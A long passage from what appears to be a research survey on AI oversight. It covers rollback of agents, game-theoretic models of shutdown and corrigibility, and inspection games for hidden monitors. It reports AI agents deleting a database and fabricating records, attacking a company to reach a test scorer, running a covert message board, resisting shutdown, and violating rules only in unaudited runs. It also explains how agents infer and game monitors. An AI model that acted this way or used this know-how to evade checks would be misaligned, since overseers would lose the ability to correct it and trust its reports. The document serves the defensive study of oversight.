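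Requiring approval interrupts harmless work as well as attacks, and Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs. Their rule treats a message as irreversible if it could leave the system after the agent has read data. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific step, while a simpler rule that required approval before any change would have paused it in 18. The difference came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak. But their rule would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about three times for every two runs.

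### Experiments with undo and rollback

Restoring local files is quick and works well in tests. *Aegis OS* (2026) restored 200 deliberately corrupted program files in about nine milliseconds. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) copied a 250-megabyte workspace before each risky command and restored it after all 20 induced failures. The copying lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, although Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%.

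Yan's system restores the workspace only when a command returns an error. If a command succeeds, the system discards the saved copy, even if the command deleted the wrong customer's records. The test therefore shows that the restore mechanism works, but the system detects technical failures rather than broken limits. Yan also acknowledges that restoring files cannot "un-send" a request to an outside service.

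Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested whether an agent finishes more work if it can return to a checkpoint of its own choice. Their system restores both the agent's working context and its files, then adds a summary of what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, the model GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rewinding and 87.8% with it. They then removed one part at a time:

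| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the agent's context | 65.9% |
| Without the summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the partial resets did worse than no reset. Resetting an agent's context but not its files leaves it with false information about its environment. An agent that returns to an earlier point without the summary is likely to repeat its mistake.

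How far back a system is reset also matters. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and preserve six deliberately damaged files. An agent that always restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. An agent that could choose a checkpoint went back to just before its mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

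This evidence all concerns honest mistakes by an agent trying to finish its task. In AgentRewind the agent decides when to rewind and writes the summary, and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback. A monitoring layer could use the same mechanism but would have to trigger it from outside the agent. It would also need another source for the summary, since an agent that had deliberately broken a limit could use the summary to pass instructions to its restored self. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) includes some adversarial tests, but they assume that the program requesting the recovery is trustworthy and do not cover a compromised operating system.

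A reset can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later legitimate change, and then restored the original file, which erased the later change every time. A method that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one if they were in separate paragraphs, but it left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line. On a busy company system, a reset that goes back a day may therefore erase everybody's work from that day.

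A reset also needs a saved copy that the agent cannot delete. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that a production team lost months of work after giving an agent access to its server.

### Faults that return after a reset

Ganssle describes a company whose customers complained that its devices were becoming slow. An unconnected input on the processor was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog was restarting it each time. The resets worked as designed but concealed the fault. Controllers of the Clementine spacecraft also used hardware resets to revive its computer about 16 times before the crash that ended the mission.

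A problem can recur after an AI system is reset if its cause lies outside the part that was restored. One agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill while retrying a corrupted record. A fresh copy would have met the same record and could have started the same loop. The cause can also lie in the model's weights. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised service in July 2026, but two days later agents trained during the earlier breach had a new covert message board running on it. One safeguard is to count resets and switch to a full shutdown after, say, three in an hour.

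The AgentRewind results suggest that telling the agent what went wrong makes a repeat less likely, but doing so would also reveal a hidden monitor. Designers who want to keep the monitor secret have to identify and remove the cause of the failure themselves.

### Evidence lost in a reset

A reset often removes the records that would show why the system exceeded its limits. Restarting a process deletes its working memory, and clearing an agent's memory deletes the notes that influenced its decision. A rebuilt environment may no longer contain the logs or the files the agent created. If a company overwrites faulty weights, investigators can't run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour.

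Ganssle wants every watchdog to leave debugging information behind, but he warns against relying on the crashed processor to save it, because the fault may have scrambled the processor too. An AI agent is also an unreliable source, but because it may misreport what happened. AI Investigations, a public collection of case files, records that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent then fabricated records and wrongly reported that rollback was impossible, so an operator who believed it would have given up on a recovery that was available.

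The safer order is to stop the system, copy its state to storage it cannot reach, and only then reset it. Guillotine's "severed" level allows this by cutting off the model while leaving its memory readable, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve weights and logs. However, a service that people depend on may have to stay offline until the copying is finished. The preserved weights are also a working copy of the faulty model. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, deleted the copies it could find elsewhere in its research systems, and began changing the encryption keys.

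## Mathematical models of a system that can foresee its own shutdown

An AI agent that reads the company's files might learn that somebody can shut it down and take that into account in its plans, whereas a program stuck in a loop cannot plan around its watchdog timer. Suppose an advertising agent's only goal is to sell shoes, and it expects to sell 100 pairs this week if it keeps running and none if it is off. The agent then has a reason to avoid shutdown, which is Russell's point when he says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps.

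Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the argument mathematically in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent can enter permanent shutdown or one of two rooms that lead to other states. If the agent could settle in any of five states, including shutdown, and each was equally likely to carry the highest reward, a patient agent would avoid shutdown in four cases out of five. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training, including goals that differ greatly in new situations.

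That assumption is hard to accept. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to expecting somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes to be undecided about stealing an albino one. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. An agent that values both shoe sales and its owner's wishes could lose more by resisting a shutdown than by accepting it. The agent in the coffee argument has a reason to resist, but the strength of that reason depends on what else it values.

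### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave their imaginary system the goal of benefiting a particular person, although it does not know exactly what that person wants. In their off-switch game, the system moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the system off. Or it can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the value of the outcome to the person.

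Suppose a purchasing agent is considering an order that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to its owner and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Placing the order at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits and the owner always blocks bad orders and approves good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the agent does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

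Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the agent's chance of being wrong if it places the order without waiting. In this version of the game, the two figures always match for an agent that leans towards acting, so it should defer only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is.

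| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a reliable owner | Owner's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its goal and of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect owner, and any chance that the owner will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the switch. Bypassing it can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

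### False trips and resistance

The owner can err by stopping a good order, which is a false trip, or by letting a bad one through. If the owner never stops a good order but lets every bad one through, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so missed violations alone never make resisting worthwhile for this agent. But if the owner blocks every bad order and also stops a share *f* of the good ones, waiting is worth 6 − 6*f*, and the agent does better by acting at once when *f* exceeds two-thirds. For an agent that is 95% confident an order is good, the threshold is only about 5%.

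Frequent false alarms can give even a well-meaning system a reason to resist, and fewer are enough if the system is confident. This complicates the design of monitoring layers because a detector looking for rare violations can easily raise more false alarms than true ones. A more sensitive detector would catch more violations but could also weaken the system's reason to cooperate.

The original paper assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the system's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The system's choice depends on just five statistics, so the balance between its uncertainty and the person's reliability does not require a bell curve.

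A stop must also carry information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's decision with a lightning strike, which is equally likely to hit a good action or a bad one. If a faulty monitor halted half of all orders at random, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2, so the agent would have a reason to get around the monitor. An automatic spending cap is similar, because it blocks any order that arrives after the money has run out, whatever the order's merits. In the game, an agent has a reason to respect the cap only if it treats the cap itself as evidence of what the owner wants.

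### What the person does not know

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has code written for one of the two. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows only which version the code was written for.

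| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running it would yield −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would yield +2. Always asking therefore yields an average of 1 over all four combinations. The pair does better, with an average of 7/4, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The assistant then bypasses the user half the time, even though they share a goal and the user is perfectly rational.

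Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often, although either change might seem likely to increase deference. Letting the assistant send short messages can have the same effect, because limited communication may allow new strategies in which it sometimes acts alone. But if the assistant can report everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. Giving a monitoring layer more data is therefore not always an improvement, and partial records may affect incentives differently from complete ones.

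Garber and colleagues also note that the original result holds only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff, as Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022. In the purchasing example, an answer from a reliable owner adds 4 to the expected value of the order. If asking reduces that value by more than 4 regardless of the answer, the agent should buy without asking.

### Agents that ignore interruptions

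A different approach is to stop the system from learning to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2016 for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA among the suitable training methods.

Ordinary SARSA and Q-learning value a step differently. Suppose an agent earns 10 for a purchase on one website and 6 on another, but a supervisor interrupts half its visits to the first site, and it earns nothing on those visits. SARSA values a visit by what the agent does next, including any interruptions, so it learns that the first site is worth 5 and switches to the second, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values a visit by the best action available afterwards, so it continues to value the first site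 at 10 and does not learn from the interruptions to avoid the supervisor.

This method applies to what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that plans with a model of the world could predict that a future interruption will cost it money, even if it has never been interrupted, unless its designers also keep interruptions out of its predictions.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set a more demanding standard, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and keep itself open to correction as it develops. Unlike the monitoring layers in earlier sections, which try to impose control from outside, corrigibility would have to be part of the system itself.

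Designers can try to make a system accept shutdown by adding a correction to its goal. If running is worth 10 to the system and shutdown is worth 0, they add 10 to the value of shutdown whenever someone presses the button. The system then has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button, which a corrigible system should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as showing that, at best, such a system becomes indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

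### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which kinds of agent would leave a shutdown button alone, trying neither to prevent nor to cause its being pressed. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will try to cause it. Most of the conditions are minimal requirements for sensible choice, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. A more debatable condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

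Thornley's next theorem shows that it is difficult for a useful agent to escape this result by having no preference about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short-run outcome with a long-run outcome. If the agent can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

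In the last theorem, Thornley shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, though patience also makes an agent useful on long tasks. For example, an agent that would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow prefers four facts today and eight tomorrow to five on each day. If it also prefers five on each day to five today followed by shutdown, it must prefer four today and eight tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown. It would therefore sacrifice a fact today to avoid being off tomorrow.

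Thorstad's main objection is that these agents have not been asked to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something foul to leaving it, but still drop it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing might be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Thornley answers that engineers can't yet be confident of training in an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad replies that occasional disobedience is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. Occasional disobedience would still be a problem, though, if the agent were meant to obey an ordinary spending limit.

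### Training an agent not to care when it stops

As a remedy, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. This drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. A fact-finding agent, for example, would still prefer five facts to four in a short run, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It plans for the possibility of a long run but will not give anything up to make one more likely.

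Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained small agents to collect coins on a grid with a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid repeatedly. When a round had two possible lengths, choosing the same length in the second round as in the first multiplied the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplied it by about 1.05. The agent could not remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose a length at random.

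On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for randomness and for collecting the coins available in the time they had chosen. Their coin scores were 11% to 18% higher than those of agents trained normally. A language model given written versions of the task scored 0.96 for randomness and 1 for coins.

A later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The training roughly halved the average probability that they did so, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. But even a 23% chance that an agent will interfere with its own shutdown is far too high for a safety mechanism.

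These scores also measure an agent's usefulness only against others that ran for the same length of time. On one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A perfectly neutral agent averages 3, while one that always delays shutdown gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the other would get 100. Thorstad shows that this loss can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues accept it because an agent that always chose the longer run would have exactly the preference they are trying to remove.

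### Making shutdown the goal

A more radical proposal is to make shutdown the system's main aim. In a simple version, the system receives negative rewards while it runs and zero once it is off, so it shuts down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that such a system is fairly safe but not very useful.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving a system the main goal of pressing its own off button and the secondary goal of doing the work people give it. The system runs in a deliberately weak inner sandbox, inside an outer one that is as strong as possible, and the button is between the two. A system too weak to escape the inner sandbox can't reach the button, so it does the work. One with a dangerous ability should be able to use it to get out, and would then shut itself down. To catch a system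 that gains unrestricted internet access, for example, the designers could tell it about a web page that triggers shutdown when anyone visits.

The design is a tripwire that the system tries to trip, so there is no reason to hide it. Conitzer sketches a proof that it would prevent developers from creating a dangerous system, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that before any system becomes dangerous, the developers test a weaker one that can already reach the button, that this system presses it immediately, and that the developers then stop building more powerful ones. The argument would fail if ability jumped suddenly, or if a system first changed the world to make sure its shutdown succeeded or copied itself before pressing the button.

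Commercial pressure could undermine the last assumption, because a company whose product keeps shutting itself down has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also considers the opposite accident, in which a society comes to depend on a system that later discovers how to reach its button.

### What no monitor can decide

All these proposals try to shape the system's incentives. A perfect detector of harmful programs would make them less important, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. The proof relies on Turing's result from the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

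1. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker.
2. Take any program and build a new one that runs it in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful only if the original one finishes.
4. The harm checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no perfect harm checker.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than its title suggests. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, point out that engineers need to check particular programs, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, but CSER replies that its designers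 could build it not to.

A limit on something countable, such as money, avoids the problem because enforcing it requires no prediction. Suppose an agent with a $500 spending limit runs a calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, tries to spend $600. Perhaps nobody can tell in advance whether it will finish, but a supervisor that holds the only key to the account can enforce the limit either way. It rejects the $600 payment if the agent attempts it, and if the calculation runs forever, the agent spends nothing. A cap on processor time works the same way, since a counter can stop any program after a set number of cycles.

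The result does apply to a rule such as "do no harm", but it rules out only a detector that never misses a violation and never trips falsely. A layer that blocks everything it cannot verify could catch every violation without contradicting the theorem, though it would trip falsely many times. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions with a small error rate.

### When shutdown becomes a threat

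*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) models the conflict between people and a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with theirs as a prisoner's dilemma. If people can shut the system down at any time, it has a reason to disable them first, and people who foresee this have more reason to shut it down early. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The paper proposes giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would lose valuable trade by fighting.

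The main objection is that the same rights would give a hostile system money and legal protection, which it could use to resist control. Another is that trade would prevent conflict only while the system needed something from people. The dilemma arises only if the system is powerful enough to attack and values its own goals above its owner's judgement. An agent like the one in the off-switch game would have no reason to attack first, because it would regard a well-judged shutdown as a benefit.

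### Idealised agents and present systems

The agents in these models have stable preferences, understand their off switch and always choose the best available option. Current AI agents are much less consistent. Conitzer notes that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output, so a model trained to complete every task might postpone a shutdown even when its instructions give shutdown priority. Thorstad cites experiments in which clearer instructions removed apparent resistance to shutdown, which suggests that some of the resistance came from confusion about the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could write the right kind of uncertainty directly into their imaginary robot, but engineers have to train it into a large model and then test whether it is there.

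The mathematical models are still useful for identifying pressures on a system. Cullen and colleagues expect future agents to be language models trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks. The pressure to finish tasks, which led OpenAI to use a separate reviewer for approvals, is a weaker and less clear-cut version of the coffee argument. How an agent responds to that pressure has to be tested. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) found that the probability that a web agent halts when it reads a stop signal depends strongly on the underlying model.

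## Mathematical models of hidden inspection

An agent that can plan around its off switch can also plan around a monitor if it knows or suspects that one exists. Whether hiding the monitor helps depends on its purpose. A monitor can deter the agent, which then stays within its limits because it expects inspection, or it can intercept a violation that the agent has already attempted. Interception works best on an agent that doesn't expect inspection.

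Suppose 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent each get one chance to overspend. A monitor inspects a tenth of them, and an inspection detects half of all violations. If every copy believes nobody is watching and overspends, the monitor catches about 50 and misses 950. If the copies know the inspection rate and it is high enough to deter them, none overspend and the monitor catches none. The company loses far less money in the second case, but it learns only in the first case that its agents overspend when they think nobody is watching.

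### The inspection game

Game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s, when governments needed ways to verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of this work. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they have an incentive to break. The same models apply to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

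In a simple version, the inspector examines a share *q* of an agent's runs, and an inspection detects a violation with probability *d*. The agent gains *g* from a violation and loses *L* if a detected violation leads to a reset. Violating does not pay when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*

If the gain is 1, the loss is 20 and an inspection detects half of all violations, *q* must exceed 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 0.1. The inspector therefore has to examine more than one run in ten. A weaker detector needs many more inspections:

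| Chance that an inspection detects the violation | Share of runs to inspect |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 5% |
| 50% | More than 10% |
| 10% | More than 50% |
| 5% or less | No share is enough |

False trips raise these figures because an agent that obeys can also be reset. If a tenth of inspections reset an agent that has done nothing wrong, obeying lowers its chance of being reset at an inspection from 50% to 10% rather than to zero, and the required share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

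An agent is deterred by the inspection rate *q* it believes in, so an inspector has to announce the rate convincingly. But inspections cost money, and once the agent obeys, the inspector is tempted to stop making them. If neither side can commit, both act at random and some violations occur. An inspector who can commit to an announced rate of random inspections does better. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, argue that under reasonable assumptions it leads to legal behaviour even when false alarms are possible.

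*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that, in a game where the other side can count the inspector's visits, the advantage lasts only while the inspector has inspections left. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the other side gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. Under the paper's formula, the inspector uses the inspection on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise saves it for the second. The other side obeys on the first day. If it sees the inspection happen, it knows there will be none on the second day and breaks the rule then, so its expected gain is 1/3.

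If the inspected party could not see whether the inspection had taken place, the inspector could pick either day with equal probability. Violating on one of the days would then have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. In this example, all the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the inspections already made. A company with a fixed budget for auditing its AI agents has the same reason to hide how much of that budget remains.

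### An agent that does not mind a reset

If an agent is indifferent to a reset, *L* is zero and no inspection rate can deter it. Blocking the violation as well makes little difference to its incentives. In the model used in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a caught offender pays a fine and also loses the gain from the offence, so *L* is the sum of the two. Without the fine, *L* equals the gain, so *q* × *d* × *L* can never exceed the gain and the agent has nothing to lose by trying.

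This puts two of the safety proposals in conflict. An agent trained by Thornley's method to have no preference about when it stops would not resist the off switch, but the threat of shutdown would not deter it either. A company that removes resistance to shutdown therefore has to rely on interception, or on the agent having some other reason to obey.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which punishment did not restrain one member, called Anchor. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it reasoned that a report against it was more conflict, so the sanctions may even have been a reward. Anchor is a single agent with an unusually provocative profile, but it illustrates how hard it is to know *L* for a system whose aims come from a prompt. The paper concludes that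 technical controls must limit an agent's actions where punishment fails.

Without deterrence, the share of violations caught is *q* × *d*, where *q* is the share of runs inspected and *d* is the share of violations the detector recognises in those runs. Software can inspect every run, which raises *q* to 1, but the detector will still miss half of all violations if *d* is 0.5. Extra secrecy helps only if it raises *d* by giving the agent less reason to disguise what it is doing.

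### When agents go after the inspector

The inspection game gives the agent two choices, to obey or to violate. A capable agent may have a third choice, to interfere with the inspection. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents could already produce the answers the test required, but they had read the published paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. An independent review found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it.

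In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless the agents' confidence that somebody will check exceeds a threshold:

threshold = *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*)

Here *h* is the danger the agents see in attacking, and *a* is how far they could alter the record the inspector will read, alone and together. If *h* and *a* are both 1, the threshold is 50%. If *a* rises to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. If the agents cannot alter the record, the threshold is 100%, and no degree of belief in the check makes an attack worthwhile.

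Expecting inspection therefore made these agents more dangerous instead of deterring them. Telling agents about a monitor is safe only if they can't reach its records. The agents were also wrong about the system they faced, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check described in the paper. Graber's model explains why hundreds of agents responded to discoveries made by a few, but not the discoveries themselves.

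### How secrecy wears out

About 1,200 agents used the message board in that incident and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so what one agent worked out could soon reach the rest. Suppose each of *N* copies that share information has an independent probability *p* of inferring that a hidden monitor exists. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* at one in a thousand, a single copy will almost certainly remain unaware, but a large group probably won't:

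| Copies sharing information | Chance that at least one infers the monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

To keep the risk below 5% with 1,000 copies, the designers would have to reduce *p* to about one in 20,000. The risk also grows over time. A single agent that keeps its memory for 1,000 days, with a one-in-1,000 chance of finding out each day, also has a 63% chance of finding out during that period.

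The table is probably too pessimistic in assuming independence. Copies of the same model tend to notice the same things, so 1,000 copies looking at identical evidence provide fewer than 1,000 independent guesses. But the formula also omits leaks from people, such as a published paper, an engineer who talks about the work, or a news report that ends up in the next model's training data. Clearing agents' memories and preventing them from communicating would slow the spread of information, but both also make agents less useful.

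Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and an agent that wrongly suspects a monitor may behave as cautiously as one that has found it. A developer therefore can't tell from good behaviour whether the monitor is still hidden.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. An army can change a stolen key in a day, but it can't easily replace every cipher machine and retrain everyone who uses them.

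The principle suggests that designers should disclose that monitoring exists but keep its timing and thresholds secret. Designers can change these after a leak, as they would change a key, but they can't make an agent's developers, users and successors forget that a monitor exists. Disclosure also preserves deterrence for any agent that does mind a reset. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends combining audits triggered by suspicious activity with random ones, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

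Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, examine what happens if the agent knows the inspection rate and also learns which runs the inspector has chosen. They simulated 500 runs, each with a 20% chance of being audited, and told the agent in advance whether each run would be audited. It attempted violations in 79.2% of runs, all of them unaudited, so the audit's estimate of the violation rate was zero. Auditing more runs would not make the estimate valid. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Gans and Holden, who similarly find that random oversight deters violations only if the agent can't find out before it acts whether it will be audited.

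Zhu and colleagues showed in experiments that a real model could exploit a visible sign of an audit when instructed to, but they did not establish that models do this spontaneously. It is safest to choose which actions to inspect after the agent has taken them, because the agent then has no selection to discover while it acts. This suits an audit that estimates how often agents break the rules, but it comes too late to stop an irreversible payment.

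*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who tests an AI system that may have bad aims, then decides whether to deploy it. The model suggests that little needs to stay secret. The system knows the whole procedure, but it can't remember earlier rounds or tell a test from the real task, so it has to behave well with the same probability each time.

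Suppose a badly motivated system gets 3 if it does what it wants in deployment, −1 if it does what the developer wants there, and 0 if the developer never deploys it. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass them all and then misbehave, and testing would be worthless. If it can't, and the developer deploys only systems that pass every test, its best plan depends on the number of tests:

| Tests | How often it behaves well | Chance that it passes them all |
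|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 67.5% | 3% |

More tests make the system behave better and also make it much more likely to reveal itself. Chen and colleagues call these effects disciplining and screening, which correspond closely to deterrence and interception. The developer in their model can't punish the system, but the system can still lose the chance to act in the real world, which it wants. With enough tests, screening works even if the system gets partial clues about whether it is being tested. The model assumes that a test can look just like the real task, which is difficult when the task involves a company's actual customers and bank accounts.

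### Hidden speed cameras in New Zealand

The best field evidence on partly hidden inspection concerns drivers. New Zealand's police have used speed cameras since 1993, at first only in signposted areas and in plain view. According to the Controller and Auditor-General's *Bringing Down the Road Toll* (2002), a camera vehicle had to be visible from at least 50 metres, and the police noticed that drivers sped up again after passing it. In mid-1997 one of the four police regions began trialling hidden cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit, while the other three kept visible cameras.

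*The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme* (Keall, Povey and Frith, 2001) evaluates the first year of the hidden camera trial. Compared with the rest of the country, speeds, crashes and casualties fell both in the signposted camera areas and on 100 km/h roads generally, whereas visible cameras had been effective mainly at their own sites. The *Hidden speed camera trial evaluation report* estimates that the crash rate on the trial region's open roads fell by 11% and casualties by 19%. Average speeds fell by only 1.6 km/h across all these roads and 3.2 km/h at camera sites.

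The police publicised the programme, so drivers knew that hidden cameras existed but not where they were. The trial tested something close to the Kerckhoffs compromise and provides little evidence about monitors whose existence is secret. It also can't isolate the effect of concealment. Hiding the cameras led the police to issue about four times as many speeding tickets as before, and the extra tickets could have deterred drivers by themselves. A politician who opposed the cameras, quoted in Scoop's *Poll-driven speed camera policy won't work*, said that a special road safety team had started work in the area at the same time. The government rejected a proposal in 2000 to extend hidden cameras to the whole country.

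The trial has a more basic weakness as a guide to AI. Drivers dislike fines, so *L* is above zero for nearly all of them, and they remember being fined. The Auditor-General distinguishes specific deterrence, which works on people already caught, from general deterrence, which works on everyone who expects to be caught. A reset that clears an agent's memory leaves no specific deterrence, because the restored agent has no record of the penalty. General deterrence would survive only if somebody told the other agents what had happened. Drivers also pool their observations far less thoroughly than 1,000 copies of one model could.

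### Deceiving the system

Secret checks can expose a system that behaves well only when watched, and it's much better to discover this in a staged test than after deployment.

The objection is that a developer who regularly deceives an AI system may later need it to believe something true. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control what AI systems remember and perceive, and already test them on many kinds of invented scenarios, so the systems could reasonably distrust what they are told. The post accepts such tests but recommends that developers decide in advance when they will be honest. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* gives the example of a company offering an AI system a deal that the system might reasonably take for another test.

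In the inspection game, this objection is also practical, because deterrence depends on the agent believing the announced inspection rate. If a developer has often told agents that nobody was watching when somebody was, its announcements carry less information, and an agent may doubt a true warning as readily as a false reassurance.

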